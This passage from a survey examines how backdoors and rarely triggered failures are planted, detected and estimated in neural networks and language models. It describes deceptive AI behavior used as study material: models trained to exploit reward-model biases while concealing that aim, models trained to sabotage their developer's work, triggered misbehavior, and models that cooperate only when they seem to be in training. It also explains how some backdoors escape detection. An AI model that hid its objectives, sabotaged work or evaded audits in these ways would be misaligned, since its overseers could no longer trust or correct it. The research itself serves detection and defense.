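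Qin, Hua and colleagues made the search easier by assuming that the defender already knows the bad behavior and wants to find the situation that causes it. For example, the defender might know that a model sometimes turns harmful, but not that it does so when told that the year is 2028. Their method searches for a change to the model's activations that produces the behavior, then looks for autoencoder features that resemble this change. It recovered the triggers of simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

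### Detectors tested on unseen models

TrojAI provides the broadest test of detection, because the organizers ran competing teams' programs on models the teams had not seen. Two approaches dominated, and neither depends on finding rarely active parts. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the detector can learn from a reference set of other models, but the signs become hard to detect in large models. Trigger inversion works backward from an output to an input that would cause it, and Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the program.

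Some detectors that did well on one set of backdoors did poorly on another. In one round with language models, the four best detectors had perfect scores on test models whose triggers all worked more than 95% of the time. When the organizers tried the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers were all less reliable, the results varied widely, and some were close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had lowered the AUC of most detectors only slightly, by a median of less than 0.05. The 12 language models are a small sample, but they show that a perfect score can depend on the backdoor being strong.

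How well a trigger can be reconstructed also depends on its type. One TrojAI team entered a 2024 competition to reconstruct triggers that researchers had planted in an image classifier. 100 people looked at the pictures each entry produced and tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight, so guessing would give 12.5%. The TrojAI entry was designed for small patches pasted onto an image. From its pictures, 92% of people identified a clownfish patch, but only 17% identified a strawberry patch. For triggers that changed the texture of the whole image, between 5% and 27% of people chose correctly. The entry still came second overall, and most of its competitors also struggled with textures.

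Reese and colleagues conclude that teams needed significant work to move a method from one kind of AI to another, and that complete removal of a backdoor remains unsolved. The near-zero attack success rates on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the second conclusion, because they show only that the known trigger stopped working, and some other input could still produce the same behavior.

### Audits without a known trigger

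An auditor may not know whether there is a trigger to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) staged such an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it had learned that reward models favor, and to conceal this objective. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human judges. Invented documents in the training data described 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training encouraged the model to exploit 47 of these biases, and it also exploited the other five.

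Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this.

| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | yes | 31 |
| 3 | weights and training data | yes | 10 |
| 4 | questions to the model only | no | over 70 |

The first team's only researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and checked which autoencoder features became active. One of them responded to text about reward-model biases, which led the researcher to the invented documents. The researcher searched for a suspicious subject and did not consider how rarely a feature was active. Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning would have found the same documents.

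Those documents made up only 0.01% of the pretraining text that the teams received, but they described the biases explicitly. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the task unrealistically easy. The objective also affected the model's answers to many ordinary requests, so it was not dormant. Although the exercise is good evidence that access to the training data helps, it is weak evidence about finding a mechanism that hardly ever operates.

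A follow-up tested behavior closer to a hidden trigger. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at its developer, Anthropic, while mostly behaving normally elsewhere. They didn't train the models to hide the sabotage. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts for these models and two harmless ones. A human auditor who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours.

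Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and usually flagged it when summarizing individual transcripts, but it lost that evidence when it combined thousands of results into overall scores. An analyst has to examine the extreme cases individually, as with ablation results averaged over ordinary text.

### Faults that nobody planted

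Planted backdoors are unusually easy targets for these searches. In Zheng's main experiments, a tenth of the training images carried the trigger, and most researchers keep only backdoors that work nearly every time. A rare mechanism that arises without being planted may have formed from far fewer examples. It does not have to produce a fixed output or overpower the rest of the input, and there may be no poisoned documents for the model to reproduce.

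TrojAI also uncovered some mechanisms that nobody had planted. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans", vulnerabilities that a clean model develops by learning a misleading shortcut. For example, if every cow in a classifier's training images stands on grass, the classifier may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that. Detectors often reported such models as poisoned. These reports counted as false positives in the competition, but they would be useful to someone who wants a reliable model.

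The methods that look for strong effects can therefore find some faults that nobody planted. But networks regularly use shortcuts like the one from grass to cows, so finding one is little evidence that these methods can find mechanisms that are rarely used and have weak effects. None of these experiments measured a detection rate for such mechanisms.

The boundary between planted and natural faults is also gradual. When Wu and Wang altered the neurons of a clean network, it also made mistakes, though fewer than the backdoored networks did and less concentrated on a single class. They suspect that some of the sensitive neurons their program deletes are unrelated to any backdoor. According to Reese and colleagues, reliably telling natural vulnerabilities from deliberate ones is among the problems that TrojAI left for future research.

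## Could any search show that no rare mechanism remains?

When a search finds nothing, either the network has no rare mechanism or the search missed one. To rule out a miss, an analyst needs an argument that also covers untested inputs. Researchers have published several such arguments, but each covers only part of the problem.

### What clean tests establish

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and testers draw n inputs independently from the same source. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give them a 5% chance of seeing none is

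p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If all n tests pass, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

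A million clean tests are thus consistent with a failure rate of up to three in a million. At that rate, a model that answers a billion queries a day would fail 3,000 times a day. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the team would need three billion clean tests. The bound also assumes that testers recognize every failure. If they notice only half, as might happen with subtly insecure code, the bound doubles to 6/n.

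The rule limits an average over randomly drawn inputs, so it gives no protection against someone who chooses the input. Random inputs almost never match a 64-bit trigger, but an attacker who knows the trigger can cause a failure every time.

A change in conditions after deployment causes a similar problem. If no input is more than k times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate can grow at most k-fold, and the bound becomes 3k/n. With a million tests and k = 1,000, the bound is 0.3%. But if a condition never occurred in testing, no value of k is large enough. For example, a model that misbehaves only when told that the year is 2028 will pass any number of tests set in earlier years.

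### Estimating an output nobody has seen

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for a better method than waiting for a failure. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input. Each model always outputs its highest-scoring token, and the task is to estimate how often it outputs a particular token. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they had measured by running about 4.3 billion inputs.

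Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. In that many runs, plain sampling has about an even chance of never producing a one-in-100,000 output. It would produce a one-in-a-billion output in roughly one out of 15,000 such sets of runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that produce the target token, sample those inputs more often than they would naturally occur, and correct for the oversampling. Suppose the search makes those inputs 10,000 times as common, and 10 of 1,000 samples produce the target. Each success counts as 1/10,000, so the estimate is 10/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in a million.

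The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, then calculates how often the target should have the highest score. The second, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into a part that favors the target and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion combinations, but it treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

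Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did best and that both approaches beat plain sampling. But their scoring made importance sampling look more reliable than it would be in practice. The penalty for an estimate of zero was infinite, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real audit. Parulekar and Liu (2026) ran the same benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using a score that can handle zeros. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returned exactly zero because the search had found no input that produced the token. Like a clean test, such a zero doesn't show that no such input exists.

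Parulekar and Liu also tried multilevel splitting, a method that breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, nine steps that each have a probability of 1/10 have a combined probability of one in a billion. Their program starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target, replaces them with altered copies of the rest, and repeats.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. An auditor might prefer that tendency, but QLD's estimate is not an upper bound, since it can still be too low for any particular token.

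Extrapolation has a more basic weakness for dormant mechanisms, because it treats a rare output as an extreme case of ordinary variation. If a backdoor's mechanism is inactive on every sampled input, the sampled activations may contain no sign of it. Splitting also depends on a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of their worst underestimates to a poor fit at the extremes. All these methods also require the searcher to know which output to look for.

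The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton worked, has since turned to simpler networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes estimates calculated from a network's weights, without running sample inputs. For wide networks with random weights, these estimates are much better than random sampling with the same amount of computation. Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* presents the conjecture behind this work, that an algorithm using a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. However, these random networks have not learned anything, and the Center says it is far from applying the approach to the most capable models.

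### Larger models and more realistic failures

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied splitting to 10 open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It estimated how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long answer and, for the open-weight models, how often it makes the model repeat itself endlessly. Some estimates took as few as 200 queries. The prompts were strings of tokens that a program generated from random numbers with the help of another language model. Changing that other model changed the estimates. Eshra and colleagues warn that their figures do not show how often the behavior would occur in deployment.

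Splitting works well here because answers can get gradually longer. A trigger that works only when complete would give the program no intermediate steps to follow. Some network backdoors respond to part of their trigger, which might provide such steps. None of these experiments included a planted backdoor, however.

A model that chooses its words at random can also fail on a prompt it usually handles well. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

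Angell and colleagues estimated such rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling needs. They added a vector to the model's activations that made harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change as in importance sampling. They also found that the estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for another. Phi-4's estimated chance of answering a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it rose to 19% for a paraphrase with the same meaning, which an adversary could find by trying different wordings.

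*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates across prompts instead. It measures each prompt's probability of producing a bad output and examines how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10^-6 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-5. The method assumes that every further tenfold increase in prompts will multiply the exponent by 5/6, as this one did. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^-4.17, or one in 15,000, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 3,000.

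Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten highest probabilities in each test set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for planning a deployment, but the method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. They did not study adversaries who adapt. A trigger absent from the test set could also cause a sudden jump that the trend would not predict.

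### Functions that can be defended

A defender might not need to find a backdoor in advance if a program could recognize the trigger when it arrived. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when this is possible. They consider a class of functions that output 0 or 1, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, and define a game:

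1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

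The defender can read the function's full description and run it on further random inputs. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins against every attacker with probability at least 1 − δ.

The trigger must be random. If attackers knew it before choosing f, they could choose an f that already made an exception for that input, then create f* by moving the exception elsewhere. In both cases, the defender would see a function with one exception and an input unrelated to it.

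For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends on the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. Functions that output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it have a VC dimension of 1, because no such function can give 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best possible chance of losing is proportional to

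VC dimension × ε

until it reaches 1/2, which is no better than guessing.

The winning method uses the function's outputs on a random sample of other inputs to predict what it would output on the suspicious input if that input had not been altered. It repeats this with fresh samples and flags the input if most predictions disagree with the actual output. Each sample must be small enough that it usually contains no altered inputs. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of including an altered input.

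Rarity therefore helps this defender, even though it hurts a tester, because a backdoor that alters fewer inputs is less likely to contaminate the defender's samples. But a neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights, so for this defense to work on a model with billions of weights, the altered inputs would have to be extremely rare. A 64-bit trigger might be rare enough, but the general method takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on such a model.

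Christiano and colleagues then limit the defender to polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for an efficient program. Any class that a program can learn efficiently from examples is also efficiently defendable. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable, because an attacker can choose circuits for which no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites circuits so that, when two circuits have the same behavior, no efficient program can tell which one a rewritten version came from.

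Combinational logic is a Boolean circuit, so this result applies to chips as well as networks. It describes the worst case, but most trojans would be easier to find. A heavily obfuscated block would also look strange to an engineer who expected readable code. In a trained network, obfuscation might not stand out, because the weights are already hard to interpret.

### Looking at structure instead of examples

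Decision trees allow a much faster defense. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and follows branches to a leaf, which gives the output. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2^-k. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance of ending at depth 30 or more is less than 1,000 × 2^-30, or about one in a million. An exception for a very rare input needs a deep leaf, so the defender can flag any input that reaches one. Like FANCI, this method identifies rare cases from the structure, without running tests, but the proof assumes all inputs are equally likely.

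One might try the same with logic formulas by flagging an input that gives some gate an unusual combination of values. Christiano and colleagues describe a counterexample found by Thomas Read. With four inputs, the normal function is x3 AND x4, and the backdoored formula is

(((x1 OR (x4 AND x2)) AND x2) OR (x4 AND x3)) AND x3

This simplifies to (x1 AND x2 AND x3) OR (x3 AND x4), which differs from the normal function only when the first three inputs are 1 and the last is 0. In longer versions, the backdoor responds to only one of 2^n inputs, yet every gate still receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the time, so no gate looks idle, as in Sturton's circuits.

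FANCI's median score would still flag the version of the formula with 65 inputs, because 63 of them have a control value of 2^-64 on the output. Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest that a defense might work if it rewrote the formula first. It is still unknown whether all formulas of polynomial size are efficiently defendable.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

In the game, the defender is given a particular input to judge because finding a backdoor without one can be impossible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect. If those assumptions hold, no efficient search can be guaranteed to find every backdoor.

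The theorem does not cover backdoors that come from ordinary training on poisoned examples, like most of those in the experiments described earlier. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that such backdoors cannot have cryptographic protection if the trigger rule enters training only through the examples' labels. The attacker's training program turns labeled examples into a working rule, and a defender with as many labeled examples could run the same program and get an equally accurate rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

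Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using inputs of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. The hard rule combines all 16 numbers using secret weights. On this rule, both sets of models scored about 50%, the same as guessing, although the attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples.

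This helps a defender who has examples of the trigger, but someone searching for an unknown backdoor has none. Half of the inputs in this experiment were triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make examples hard to obtain by making triggers rare. In another experiment, an existing method generated likely triggers from the model, and the defender labeled them by watching how the model responded. This worked for triggers made of a few strings, but usually did not succeed within 10,000 examples when ten strings had to appear together. The method was also given the output to look for.

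None of these theorems covers mechanisms that nobody planted. The undetectability result assumes an attacker who hid the mechanism, and the defendability results assume a trigger drawn at random, so neither shows whether unplanted mechanisms are hard or easy to find. Christiano and colleagues are interested in models that learn to cooperate only when they appear to be in training, and they point out that this behavior would come from the model's architecture and training data. A defense that learns a replacement function might then learn the same behavior, so its predictions would match the model's output and it would detect nothing. They consider methods that examine a network's structure more promising, but have few examples of them. They also suggest giving the defender access to the training process, which might reveal a trigger that can't be found in the finished weights.

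### Guarantees for a defined class

A guarantee against hardware trojans also covers only a stated class of trojans, under stated conditions. HaTCh's guarantee, for example, assumes limits on how many wires reveal the trigger, how long the trojan takes to act and how often its output looks normal.

| Basis | Guarantee | What it covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| n clean tests | failure rate below 3/n, with 95% confidence | failures that testers recognize | later inputs come from the same source |
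| HaTCh | very small chance of missing a trojan | trojans within its three limits | the tests resemble normal use |
| Proof about a chip | no input breaks the stated property | every mechanism that would break it | the property and the model of the chip are right |
| Defendability | a program can recognize the trigger | backdoors in a defendable class of functions | the trigger is random and few inputs change |
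| Kaneko's theorem | the defender can reconstruct the trigger rule | backdoors installed through labels | the defender has enough labeled examples |

The hardware classes mostly describe the trojan itself. An engineer can't be sure that a hidden trojan fits HaTCh's limits, but can raise them, which takes more computation. Kaneko's class depends on how the backdoor got into the model, and the defendability game depends on how the backdoor's trigger was chosen. A buyer who receives only the finished weights may be unable to check either.

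A proof comes closest to ruling out every rare mechanism, because it doesn't depend on how a mechanism arose. But as with chips, a proof covers only the properties someone has specified. Nobody has fully specified what a language model should output for every prompt, so a proof could cover only narrower properties that someone can state precisely.
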